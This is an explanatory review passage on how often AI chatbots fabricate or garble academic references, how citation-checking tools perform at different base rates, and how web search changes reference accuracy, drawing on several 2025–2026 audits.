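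The same problem occurs in law. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested whether AI agents could spot invented citations in legal documents. CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions, lacked 132 of the genuine citations in the test. The more capable agents usually searched elsewhere for the missing cases, but an agent that relied on the database alone could easily mistake them for invented ones.

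A search may also fail for reasons unrelated to the work, since databases limit automated requests and some refuse them. İlter therefore separates "not found", where every search finished without a match, from "not checked", where at least one search failed. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes another checking tool, which has a label for references that databases wouldn't be expected to contain, such as unpublished manuscripts. Large audits can correct for ordinary gaps in database coverage statistically. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a study of 111 million references, does this by counting only the rise in unmatched references since chatbots became common. This method can't show whether any particular reference is fabricated.

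Dead links cause similar false alarms. A web page may have moved or disappeared since it was cited. Other links never worked, because the digital library of the ACM, a computing society, displays some identifiers that look like DOIs but were never registered. İlter found two of these in references to real papers.

The opposite mistake is to accept an invented work because its identifier works. Seifi and Seyfi found three fabricated references with working identifiers. Nine of the 13 fabrications İlter found were *chimeric* references, İlter's term for those that combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One had the correct identifier of a real paper on Self-Refine, a method by which a model improves its own answers, but its authors were invented and "with GPT-4" had been added to the title.

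Chimeric references can get past several checks. İlter's program first flagged 49 references as possible fabrications, but only five of the 13 actual fabrications were among them. The other eight resembled real works closely enough to pass as partial matches. The program then compared the authors' names, but this exposed only two of the nine chimeric references. In five cases, the altered title no longer led to the real paper, so the program had no authors to compare. İlter found the rest by reading the entries, with an AI assistant preparing the verdicts, and nobody else checked them independently.

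### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that a program catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. Whether its flags deserve trust depends on the *base rate*, the share of all the references that are fabricated. The base rate may be 40% in a list that a chatbot wrote from memory, but it is likely to be far lower in a published paper. For 10,000 references:

| | 40% fabricated | 1% fabricated |
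|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | 4,000 | 100 |
| Fabricated references flagged | 3,800 | 95 |
| Real references flagged | 120 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 3,800 ÷ 3,920 = 97% | 95 ÷ 293 = 32% |

The program is equally good in both cases. When fabrication is rare, though, there are so many real references that even 2% of them outnumber the fabrications. In general, with a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*:

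share of flags that are right = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The false-alarm rate matters most when editors screen papers. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers on *HALLMARK*, a benchmark of 2,526 references with 14 kinds of fault, and found false-alarm rates from 4% to 70%. The program with the 4% rate only looks up DOIs, and it caught just 22% of the faulty references.

Database access raised GPT-5.1's detection rate from 84% to 97%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 41% to 48%, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search returned nothing. Kim and colleagues got much better results by having a rule-based program, bibtex-updater, check every reference first and pass only the uncertain ones to a language model. They designed this program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper limit.

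Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five freely available tools that they had not built themselves on 104 references from three documents, after checking each reference by hand. Each tool caught between 18 and 32 of the 33 problematic references and wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound ones. The sample is small, but these results are much worse than those from most developers' tests of their own tools.

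Li and colleagues report some of the best results with CiteTracer, a *multi-agent* system, in which several language models handle different tasks. It looks for each reference in its own memory, then follows any links, then searches eight scholarly databases and finally the web, stopping as soon as it has enough evidence that the reference is real. Separate models judge the doubtful cases. Besides "real" and "hallucinated", CiteTracer uses the label "potential" for cases that the evidence cannot settle, such as "Kate" in place of "Katherine".

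CiteTracer correctly diagnosed 97.1% of 2,450 test references, which the researchers had made from real ones, often by altering a single field. It wrongly flagged 3.3% of the real references in this set when it received them as structured data and 6.8% when it had to read them from a PDF. In a second test, it flagged 97.1% of 957 faulty references from papers that two conferences had rejected, and classed the remaining 28 as "potential". The conference organisers had already identified all 957, so the second test does not measure how CiteTracer handles fabrications that people overlook or how often it flags sound references in real papers.

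Shi and colleagues tested their own multi-agent system, CiteAudit, on two collections of references. In the first, which they generated, 41% of the references were fake, and 94.7% of the system's flags were correct. In the second, which they gathered from real manuscripts, 14% were fake, and only 74.9% of the flags were correct. The lower share of fakes explains most of this drop, because with the same detection and false-alarm rates as in the first collection, about 80% of the flags would have been correct.

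In the same tests, GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the generated collection but 1,379 of the 2,889 from manuscripts (48%), a difference the base rate cannot explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 94% of the real references in the generated collection but only 26% of those from manuscripts. Shi and colleagues describe the results for the two collections as strongly consistent, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They also noticed that chatbots did not reliably search even when told to, which may have contributed to the errors.

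The last column of the next table applies the formula to the published rates, assuming that 1% of the references are faulty:

| Tool | Faulty references caught | Real references flagged | Flags that would be right at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone (Kim and colleagues) | 22% | 4% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search (Kim and colleagues) | 92% | 16% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 with databases (Kim and colleagues) | 97% | 48% | 2% |
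| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Kim and colleagues) | 99% | 4% | 21% |
| HalluCiteChecker (Badalova and Mayr) | 55% | 28% | 2% |
| CheckIfExist (Badalova and Mayr) | 94% | 48% | 2% |
| RefChecker (Badalova and Mayr) | 97% | 51% | 2% |
| CiteAudit, real manuscripts (Shi and colleagues) | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| CiteTracer, PDF input (Li and colleagues) | 99.8% | 7% | 13% |

Even the best of these tools would produce almost four false alarms for every correct flag. The rows do not rank the tools, because the tests differ in their references and in what they count as faulty. A tool called Hallucinator, which mainly compares titles and authors, caught 29 of Badalova and Mayr's 33 problematic references but only 27% of the faulty ones that Li and colleagues gave it as PDFs. Many of the faulty references in Li and colleagues' test had a wrong year, page number or identifier, which Hallucinator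 is not designed to catch. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, the top-ranked tool depended on whether they counted inaccurate references to real works as hallucinations.

A flag is therefore a reason to look a reference up by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, did this for the references its program flagged. Most were ordinary errors or acceptable variants, and 30 were hallucinated. Li and colleagues add that even a confirmed error does not show that an author intended to deceive.

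### Checks that need no database

Naser also proposes two shortcuts. One is to ask several models, or one model several times, and keep only the references that come up more than once, because real references tend to recur. Requiring two models to agree raised the share of titles that matched a real work from 16.5% to 87.4%. When Naser asked a single model three times, only 28.6% of the references that appeared once were real, a far lower share than among those that recurred.

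In Naser's study, 16.5% of the references named by only one model were real, compared with 95.6% of those named by three or more, which Naser describes as a 5.8-fold improvement. By the same standard, 58% of all the references were real, so the gain over an unfiltered list is smaller. Keeping only shared references also discards every real work that only one model mentions, and these works are likely to be less famous. Agreement between related models may also be weaker evidence, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared far more titles than most pairs did, perhaps because they learned from similar data.

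The other shortcut is a classifier, a small program that uses only the text of the reference. Naser trained one on 27 features, including the length of the title, the number of authors and the form of the DOI. Hallucinated references tended to list fewer authors and more recent years, and only 5% of them contained "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.876, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

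The classifier did less well on models that were not in its training data. The average AUC fell to 0.834, and for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 it was 0.672. Its training labels came from Naser's matching formula, with probable matches counted as hallucinated, so it learned to recognise references that score below 80, many of which describe real works. Naser suggests using it to decide which references to look up first, and estimates that this could avoid 40–60% of the database searches.

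## How often are references wrong when a chatbot answers from memory?

The first careful counts date from 2023, when Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited did not exist, compared with 18% for GPT-4. Of the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors.

Newer chatbots still fabricate references and make errors in them. Seifi and Seyfi ran one of the cleanest recent tests, because they switched web search off and told the chatbots to use only what they had learned in training. On 10 March 2026, they asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok-4 for ten peer-reviewed references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in the intensive care of brain injuries. The prompt warned against fabrication. Of all 300 references, 55.0% contained an error, counting even a typo in an author's name, and 28.3% were fabricated.

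### Differences between chatbots

The averages hide large differences between the three chatbots, each of which gave 100 references:

| | Fully accurate | Minor error | Major error | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 13% | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 31% | 25% | 17% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 27% | 7% | 16% | 50% |

GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 have similar error rates if every error counts (69% and 73%), but their errors affect a reader quite differently. Most of GPT-5.3's faulty references describe a real paper that a search should find, while half of all the references Grok-4 listed don't lead to a real paper.

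Even the gap between 27% and 50% could be due to chance. References in the same answer tend to be good or bad together, so 100 references from ten answers provide less information than 100 independent ones. After adjusting for this, Seifi and Seyfi estimated that Grok-4's fabrication rate was 1.85 times GPT-5.3's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 3.59. DeepSeek-V3's lead over both remained statistically significant after the same adjustment.

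Grok-4's accuracy also varied widely between topics. All ten of its references on refractory intracranial pressure (pressure inside the skull that resists treatment) were accurate, although GPT-5.3 got nine out of ten wrong on that topic. On two other topics, all of Grok-4's references had errors. Each chatbot answered each topic only once, so Grok-4 might not repeat its perfect list if asked again.

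Uçar and colleagues also kept web search off in their December 2025 rosacea study, and counted a reference as hallucinated only if it matched no publication. ChatGPT-5.2 gave 152 references and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 103. The researchers report hallucination rates for single answers, not for each chatbot overall. These ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek had no obvious advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave only 43 references, and just one of its six answers with references included an invented work. It gave no specific sources for the other 14 questions, which avoided fabrication but left the reader with nothing to check.

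Naser's audit is far larger, covering 69,557 references from ten models that had no web search. Its hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%, counting probable matches as hallucinated. IntuitionLabs (2026) reports that *GhostCite* found a wider range, 14.23% to 94.93% across 13 models.

### What Naser's rates include

Naser's rates for the ten models seem to cover more than answers from memory. When prompts asked for recent advances, 74.1% of the references counted as hallucinated, compared with 55.0% when prompts asked for the most important and influential papers. The rate for all 69,557 references is 41.7%, so the total must include other references with a much lower rate.

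The likely explanation is that Naser used two kinds of prompt. Naser asked models to list at least eight papers from memory, but also gave them lists of candidate papers and asked them to pick the five most relevant. A model that copies a title from a list is unlikely to get it wrong.

Naser does not state how many references the 74.1% and 55.0% are based on. The test statistic for the difference between them is consistent with a total of about 23,000 if the two groups were the same size, while the number of prompts suggests a total nearer 39,000. The published numbers are not enough to determine which is right, but both are well below 69,557.

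This affects the comparison between models. The design implies that each model answered about 606 prompts with lists, which would yield about 3,000 references picked from those lists. GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 references in total and GPT-5-nano only 3,293, while each of the other eight models gave between 6,800 and 9,000. Most of the two GPT-5 models' references may therefore have come from the lists. If so, GPT-5-mini's 11.4% is weak evidence about its memory, and the apparent improvement from GPT-4o-mini's 45.3% is doubtful.

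The other eight models have similar totals, so they are easier to compare with each other. Their rates run from 28.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. If probable matches count as real, the range is 11.8% to 23.8%, and Llama 4 Maverick has the lowest rate instead of DeepSeek. All of these rates are probably too low for references from memory, since they also appear to include references picked from the lists.

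### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested whether a chatbot does better on well-studied subjects within a single field. In June 2025, they asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on major depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance). Depression has by far the largest literature of the three, and body dysmorphic disorder has the smallest. The researchers do not report whether web search was on.

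GPT-4o wrote two reviews of each disorder, one general and one on digital treatments, with 176 references in all. The researchers called a reference fabricated if they could find no publication that closely matched its title and authors, and accurate only if every detail was right.

| | References | Fabricated | Real, with errors | Fully accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 68 | 4 (6%) | 23 (34%) | 41 (60%) |
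| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 (28%) | 17 (28%) | 26 (43%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 (29%) | 24 (50%) | 10 (21%) |
| All | 176 | 35 (20%) | 64 (36%) | 77 (44%) |

(The paper's abstract gives 20 accurate references for body dysmorphic disorder, but its results section and table both give 10.)

The share of fully accurate references falls steadily as the literature gets smaller. The effect of a narrower question is less clear. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o fabricated 46% of the references in the review of digital treatments and 17% in the general review. For body dysmorphic disorder, it fabricated 24% in the review of digital treatments and 32% in the general one, but there were too few references to rule out chance. GPT-4o also got more details right in the narrower review of body dysmorphic disorder.

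Each of the six reviews is a single answer, so one answer that happened to be unusually bad could considerably shift the results for its disorder. The significance tests also treat the references as independent, without an adjustment like Seifi and Seyfi's, so they overstate the certainty of the differences. Still, the difference between depression and the other two disorders is large enough to take seriously, and it fits Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 reproduced frequently cited papers more accurately.

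In Seifi and Seyfi's test, the fabrication rate across the three chatbots also varied by topic, from 6.7% for blood pressure management after a brain haemorrhage to 50.0% for multimodal monitoring (tracking several signals from an injured brain at once). As a possible explanation, they note that trials with thousands of patients have addressed the first topic, while the second has no large randomised trials and its terms vary between hospitals. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results and call it exploratory.

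Chatbots can get details wrong even on a topic with a strong literature, such as blood pressure. Only two of the 30 references on that topic were fabricated, but 17 contained some error, slightly more than the average for all topics. Most of these errors were incorrect details about real papers.

Naser found that the hallucination rate varied by discipline. It was 26.6% for language processing and AI, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science, and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser attributes the differences to training data, since AI researchers post most of their work freely online, while structural engineers publish largely in subscription journals.

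The references that match real works also tend to be to famous papers. In Naser's audit, the median matched paper had between about 360 and 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in the four fields. Naser's choice of papers for the lists may explain some of this difference. Still, chatbots probably recall the standard works on a subject better than the less obvious ones.

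### Requests for recent papers

All ten models Naser tested had a higher hallucination rate when the prompt asked for recent work. The increase ranged from 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout. Recent papers have fewer mentions in the training data, and some came out after the model's training ended.

But the two prompts also differed in the dates they allowed. One asked for the most important papers on a topic and set no dates, so a model could choose the most famous works of several decades. The other allowed only papers from 2020 to 2025. Part of the gap may come from the second prompt leaving fewer famous papers to choose from.

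The scoring may also add to it. Under Naser's formula, a reference with the wrong year can score at most 80, the minimum for a confirmed match, so any further error makes it count as hallucinated. The year can easily be mismatched when a recent paper appeared as a preprint in one year and in a journal in another.

Seifi and Seyfi also required references from 2020 or later, so their 55.0% comes from a fairly hard but realistic request, since doctors usually want current evidence. The researchers note that they cannot separate the effect of recency from that of topic, because some topics may have more new literature than others.

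### Missing and misleading identifiers

In Seifi and Seyfi's test, 54.1% of the fabricated references had no identifier (a DOI or a PubMed number), compared with 26.0% of the references to real works. They suggest that GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 tend to leave out an identifier when they lack a reliable one.

Much of this gap comes from differences between the chatbots. DeepSeek-V3 seldom fabricated a work and nearly always gave an identifier, including for all eight of its fabrications, so it lowers the share of real works with no identifier. The contrast is weaker within each of the other two chatbots. The published figures imply that GPT-5.3 left out the identifier in 59% of its fabricated references and 36% of its other references. For Grok-4, the shares were 60% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.

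Whether a reference has an identifier is therefore only weak evidence of whether it is real. Of the 198 references that had one, 39 were fabricated. Three of those 39 had working identifiers, and Seifi and Seyfi classed the rest of the identifiers as wrong or broken, a category that includes codes leading to an unrelated paper.

Linardon and colleagues found that 33 of GPT-4o's fabricated references included a DOI. Of these DOIs, 21 opened a real but unrelated article and 12 did not work. Someone who checked only whether each link opened would have accepted nearly two-thirds of these fabricated references.

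### Does a chatbot cite sources without being asked?

The models Naser tested gave no formal references in 3,030 answers when the prompts did not ask for any, and Naser concludes that asking for references causes all the fabrication.

The experiment cannot show this because the prompts prohibited citing papers or authors, both in the general instructions and in the question. The result shows that all ten models can follow an instruction not to cite. A proper test would ask the question without mentioning sources.

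Naboulsi's experiment with open models came closer to that. Even when the prompt didn't ask for citations, about a third of the post-trained models' answers contained a fabricated reference, though that estimate is probably too high. Commercial chatbots may behave differently, but the result suggests that asking for citations increases fabrication and is not its only cause.

In most audits, researchers ask the chatbot directly for references, often for a fixed number of them. Uçar and colleagues asked for them only after the chatbot had answered, because they expected ordinary users to want an explanation first. Error rates from direct requests apply when someone wants a reading list, but they are a poor guide to how many invented sources a person meets in everyday conversations with a chatbot.

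### One review, eight times

Kutluay and Kondil (2026), in *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, found that one repeated reference can make a chatbot look much more accurate. In March 2026, they asked ChatGPT-5.3 how to treat open fractures, in which the broken bone is exposed through a wound. They then asked for three PubMed-indexed references for each of the 15 topics in its answer. Web search was on, but the output didn't show whether the chatbot had used it.

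Of the 45 references, 11 (24.4%) matched the PubMed record in every detail, 19 (42.2%) described a real article but contained errors, and 15 (33.3%) did not count as valid PubMed articles. The researchers also put real books and guidelines in the last group, so not all 15 were fabricated.

Eight of the 11 accurate references were to the same review article, which ChatGPT had listed under eight different topics. The 45 references came from only 36 different sources, and just four of those sources had a fully accurate reference:

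| | Fully accurate | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reference counted | 11 | 45 | 24.4% |
| Each source counted once | 4 | 36 | 11.1% |

Both figures are valid. The first is the chance that a reference picked at random from the answer is correct. The second is closer to what someone compiling a bibliography needs, because eight copies of one correct reference add only one entry.

Kutluay and Kondil suspect that their prompt contributed to the problem. If a chatbot can correctly cite only one suitable paper on a topic, it can fill a quota of three by repeating a paper from another topic or inventing one. Consistent with this, in the eight topics where the repeated review appeared, the other references earned 28% of the available accuracy points, compared with 38% for references in the seven topics without it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not test the difference.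 Seifi and Seyfi's demand for exactly ten references could have had a similar effect.

Repetition probably also makes Naser's rates look better than they should. Naser ran each prompt three times and counted a reference every time it appeared. Real works recur more often than invented ones, so counting each title once would give a larger share of invented references.

### Single references and whole lists

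An entire reference list is less likely to be correct than a single reference. Bernstein and colleagues put 70 questions based on orthopaedic guidelines to ChatGPT-5 five times each in February and March 2026, with web search available. Of the 2,736 references it gave, 7.13% were missing from PubMed or did not exist, and 49.34% were correct in all seven fields the graders checked. Of the 350 answers, 28 (8.00%) had a completely correct reference list.

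Even 8% is more than random errors would produce. The median answer had eight references. If each had a 49.34% chance of being correct, independently of the rest, all eight would be correct only 0.4% of the time. The correct references must have clustered in certain answers. Some questions may have concerned better-known studies, or ChatGPT may have searched the web for some answers and not for others. Without a record of its searches, it is not possible to distinguish between these explanations.

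In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues tested five chatbots with health questions designed to push them towards misinformation, in an audit published in *BMJ Open*. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2. The news site ScienceAlert reports that the researchers asked for ten references at a time, that the median completeness score was 40%, and that none of the 25 attempts produced a fully accurate list. Neither these accounts nor the BMJ Group press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, mention whether web search was on.

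The errors behind the 40% completeness score ranged from wrong authors and broken links to papers that do not exist, so the score does not mean that the chatbots invented 60% of the references. There could also be no perfect list even if most references were accurate. If 70% of references were fully accurate and errors were independent, a list of ten would be perfect only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰), and about half of audits with 25 lists would find no perfect one.

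### Why the published rates are so far apart

Some of the spread disappears when studies count the same thing. The next table separates works that the researchers could not find from references that were right in every detail they checked:

| Study | Date of test | Chatbot | Web search | Work not found | Every checked detail right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linardon and colleagues | June 2025 | GPT-4o | Not reported | 19.9% | 43.8% |
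| Seifi and Seyfi | March 2026 | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4 | Off | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | February–March 2026 | ChatGPT-5 | Available, use unknown | 7.1% | 49.3% |
| Kutluay and Kondil | March 2026 | ChatGPT-5.3 | Available, use unknown | 33.3%, including books and guidelines | 24.4% |

In three of the four studies, a little under half of the references were entirely correct. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since Seifi and Seyfi's 45.0% averages one good chatbot and two poor ones. The studies also checked different details. In both orthopaedic studies, a wrong PubMed number was enough to fail a reference. This was the most common error in Bernstein and colleagues' test, affecting 37.28% of references. Seifi and Seyfi analysed identifiers separately from their accuracy scale.

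That difference may help explain the two results for GPT-5.3. In the same month, it got 31% of its references on brain injuries fully right without web search, and 24.4% of those on open fractures with search available. The topics, prompts and standards of accuracy all differed, so the results don't show that search made GPT-5.3 worse.

The choice of denominator can matter as much as the standard. *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research* describes a March 2026 test of the free versions of ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and Perplexity, in which the researchers did not control web search. They requested 360 references to articles and received 273 references, of which 190 were to articles. Of those 190, 128 matched the published record exactly, which is 67.4% of the article references supplied, or 35.6% of those requested. The lower figure counts stopping early as a failure, although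 stopping early may be better than inventing the rest.

Grok did best in that test, with 71 exact matches out of 90 references, but Grok-4 had the highest fabrication rate in Seifi and Seyfi's test. The two teams tested different versions under different conditions, and neither result supports a general ranking of the companies.

For similar reasons, the figures do not show a clear trend since 2023. GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its references in Walters and Wilder's test, and GPT-5.3 fabricated 27% in Seifi and Seyfi's, but the tasks were different. GPT-4 was writing short papers on broad subjects for first-year students, while GPT-5.3 had to name ten recent papers on each of ten specialist topics. To find out whether memory has improved, researchers would need to test several generations of models with the same prompts and scoring rule, and with web search off.

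The audits also lag behind the chatbots. *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research* appeared in November 2026, more than seven months after its tests. It covered a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4o, which Linardon and colleagues had already tested in June 2025. None of the audits described here covers a model released after March 2026, so the rates they report may not hold for newer models.

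## How much does web search improve the references?

Web search makes invented references much rarer. It does less to prevent wrong details, weak sources and unsupported claims, because the model still has to choose among the pages it finds, read them correctly and attach each one to the right sentence.

### How a search-based answer gets its citations

Suppose that a user asks how often GPT-4 invents references, and that the best source is Walters and Wilder's paper, which gives 18%. The chatbot goes through several steps before it can cite the paper, and each can introduce an error:

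| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Writing a search query | The query leaves out "GPT-4", so the results are about other models |
| Retrieving pages | The search engine returns a different study and misses this one |
| Selecting pages | The model uses a blog post about the paper instead of the paper, and repeats the blogger's mistakes |
| Writing the answer | The model gives GPT-3.5's figure, 55%, for GPT-4 |
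| Attaching links | The model puts the link on the wrong sentence, or writes an address from memory that leads nowhere |

The chatbot may also skip the search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models that could search the web. GPT-5.3 searched the web on 140 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. When a model doesn't search, it answers from memory, even if the user has left web search on.

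The same researchers collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The exported histories often include the search queries and the pages found, as well as the links in the answer. When ChatGPT searched, it wrote about three queries per question and got back about 43 links, of which it cited only a few. Reddit and YouTube were the most common sites in ChatGPT's and Grok's search results but never appeared in Claude's.

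About 5% of the links that ChatGPT and Claude cited were not among their search results, compared with under 1% for Grok and none for DeepSeek. The models presumably produced most of these links from memory.

Misplaced links were much more common. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and had language models compare each claim with the retrieved pages. The link directly after a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases, depending on the chatbot. Many of the other claims had support from a link elsewhere in the answer, or from a page that the search found but the answer didn't cite. At least 15–20% had no support in any of these pages. So a chatbot hasn't necessarily made up a sentence when the link fails to support it, but the reader has no easy way to find the right page.

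### The same model with and without search

The cleanest way to measure the effect of search is to test the same model with and without it. Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, did this with ChatGPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also tested an older version of each chatbot without search. They asked all six setups for references on 25 ear, nose and throat topics, repeated the requests on three consecutive days, and checked the 1,947 references returned.

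ChatGPT-4.1 with search did best, getting every detail right in 51% of its references. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search came second, at 41%, and the four versions without search all did worse. A reference could leave out the DOI and still count as correct. Wholly false references made up between 0% and 26% of the total, depending on the version and the day.

Searching may cause some errors in the details. Pastucha and colleagues noticed that wrong author names often belonged to other works listed on the same web page. Many wrong DOIs differed from the right one only in the last digit, and the researchers suspect that chatbots took some of them from neighbouring entries in a table of contents. A model working from memory can make the same kind of mistake, but when a chatbot searches, the correct details may have been on the page it found.

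Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, separated bad references from unsupported claims. They asked GPT-5.2 (in its "thinking" mode) and Claude Opus 4.5 questions based on research papers, half of them obscure and half famous, and told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge then looked up the sources and, where possible, read the full text. The published failure rates imply the following breakdown of the claims:

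| | Reference wrong or source not found | Reference right, claim unsupported | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the bad references from both models' answers. It also halved the share of Claude's claims that cited a real source that didn't support them, but barely changed that share for GPT-5.2. The small change slightly understates the benefit for GPT-5.2, because it had many more correct references once it could search. Among claims with a correct reference, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Claude.

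Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often could not open the PDFs their searches found. A model might then have only an abstract or a search snippet, which is enough to identify a paper but not to describe its details. They also found that Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often, while GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from citing secondary sources that are easier to read.

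The benefit also depended on the subject. On medical guidelines, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with either fault from 74.0% to 48.8%. On legal questions, the share was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it.

### Comparisons between chatbots

Most other studies compare one company's chatbot with another's, which makes the effect of search hard to isolate. In August 2025, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy asked nine chatbots six common patient questions about surgery (*Trust, truth and transparency*, 2026). They asked each question once as written and once with "Please provide references" added, and collected 1,249 references.

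The average hallucination rate was 34% for Grok 3, 25% for DeepSeek's DeepThink mode, 10% for DeepSeek R1 and 2% for ChatGPT-5. The other five chatbots had none. These rates include irrelevant sources as well as invented ones, and the two highest are each based on fewer than 30 references.

The four chatbots with hallucinated references were also the only ones that never cited sources unless asked. The other five usually or always cited sources unprompted. This is likely because those five searched the web by default, while at least some of the other four produced references from memory when asked. But Sidhu and colleagues do not report which answers used a search, and the chatbots differ in many other ways.

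Some of the real sources were poor. The three researchers, all clinicians, rated the quality of each source from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-5 had the lowest average, 2.39, because more than half of its references were to health portals, news sites and blogs. It cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. The real references from Grok 3 and both DeepSeek modes averaged more than 4, although these three had the highest hallucination rates. A chatbot can thus have a low hallucination rate and still cite poor sources, or the reverse. ChatGPT-5 Think did well on both measures, with no hallucinated references and an average quality of about 4.5.

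In August and September 2024, 13 medical librarians compared six chatbots with PubMed. Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, report how many references the librarians could not match to any source. They counted references with some wrong details as real:

| Chatbot | References given | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 177 | 71% |
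| Gemini | 153 | 63% |
| Copilot | 202 | 42% |
| Claude | 138 | 27% |
| Perplexity | 334 | 3% |
| OpenEvidence | Not given as a total | 0% |

Perplexity is built around web search, so its low rate of invented references fits the idea that search prevents them. Copilot (formerly Bing AI) fits less well. On one of the two topics, all 30 references in its first answers were real, but when the librarians asked for "additional" articles three more times, 44 of the next 90 were invented. Copilot may have found a few suitable papers by searching and then filled the later lists from memory, but the study did not record its searches.

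A chatbot that gives real references can still be an inefficient way to search the literature. The librarians needed 44 prompts to get 42 different relevant articles from Perplexity. Two simple PubMed searches returned 41, although the librarians had to pick them out of 134 results.

*Assessing the Performance of 8 AI Chatbots in Bibliographic Reference Retrieval* (Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista, 2026) ranked the chatbots in almost the opposite order to Sidhu and colleagues. It checked 400 references across five fields from free chatbots, and only 26.5% were entirely accurate. Copilot, Perplexity and Claude had the highest failure rates, while Grok and DeepSeek invented no references. Sidhu and colleagues found no hallucinated references from Perplexity, and the worst results from Grok 3 and DeepSeek.

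Differences in version, settings, subject and scoring could all contribute to this reversal. The tests that compare the same model with search on and off are better evidence for the effect of search, although they cover only four models.

### Specialised medical tools

OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers healthcare professionals' questions from the medical literature, invented no references in the librarians' test. Ettien and colleagues think it may look references up in existing collections instead of generating them with a language model, but its developers have not revealed its sources. OpenEvidence was also the most consistent chatbot. A librarian had an 87% chance of seeing any given article that it provided, compared with 21% for the real articles from ChatGPT.

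In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found the same reliability on a narrower subject, hypospadias, a birth defect in which the urethra opens on the underside of the penis. In April 2025, they put ten questions from parents to the free versions of five chatbots and asked for sources. All 47 of OpenEvidence's references were verifiable.

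DeepSeek invented 13 of its 39 references. Another 20 only mentioned a guideline in general terms, so 13 of the 19 references specific enough to look up did not exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none, but 34 of its 40 references were general mentions of guidelines. A low fabrication rate can mean that a chatbot cites real works, or that it cites nothing precise enough to check.

OpenEvidence did much worse on the advice itself. Eight clinicians looked for unsafe statements in the answers and raised 78 concerns. Half were about OpenEvidence, including five of the nine severe ones. For example, it recommended routine hormone treatment before surgery for distal hypospadias, which the reviewers judged inappropriate. Only two concerns were about Gemini, both mild.

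Kang and colleagues checked whether the cited works existed, but not whether they supported the advice. The unsafe statements could have come from misreading good papers, relying on unsuitable ones, or the model's memory. The study does show that a chatbot can cite only real works and still give bad advice. Experts who didn't know which chatbot wrote each answer also ranked OpenEvidence near the bottom for the reliability of its sources, and Gemini at the top.

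### Finding a news article

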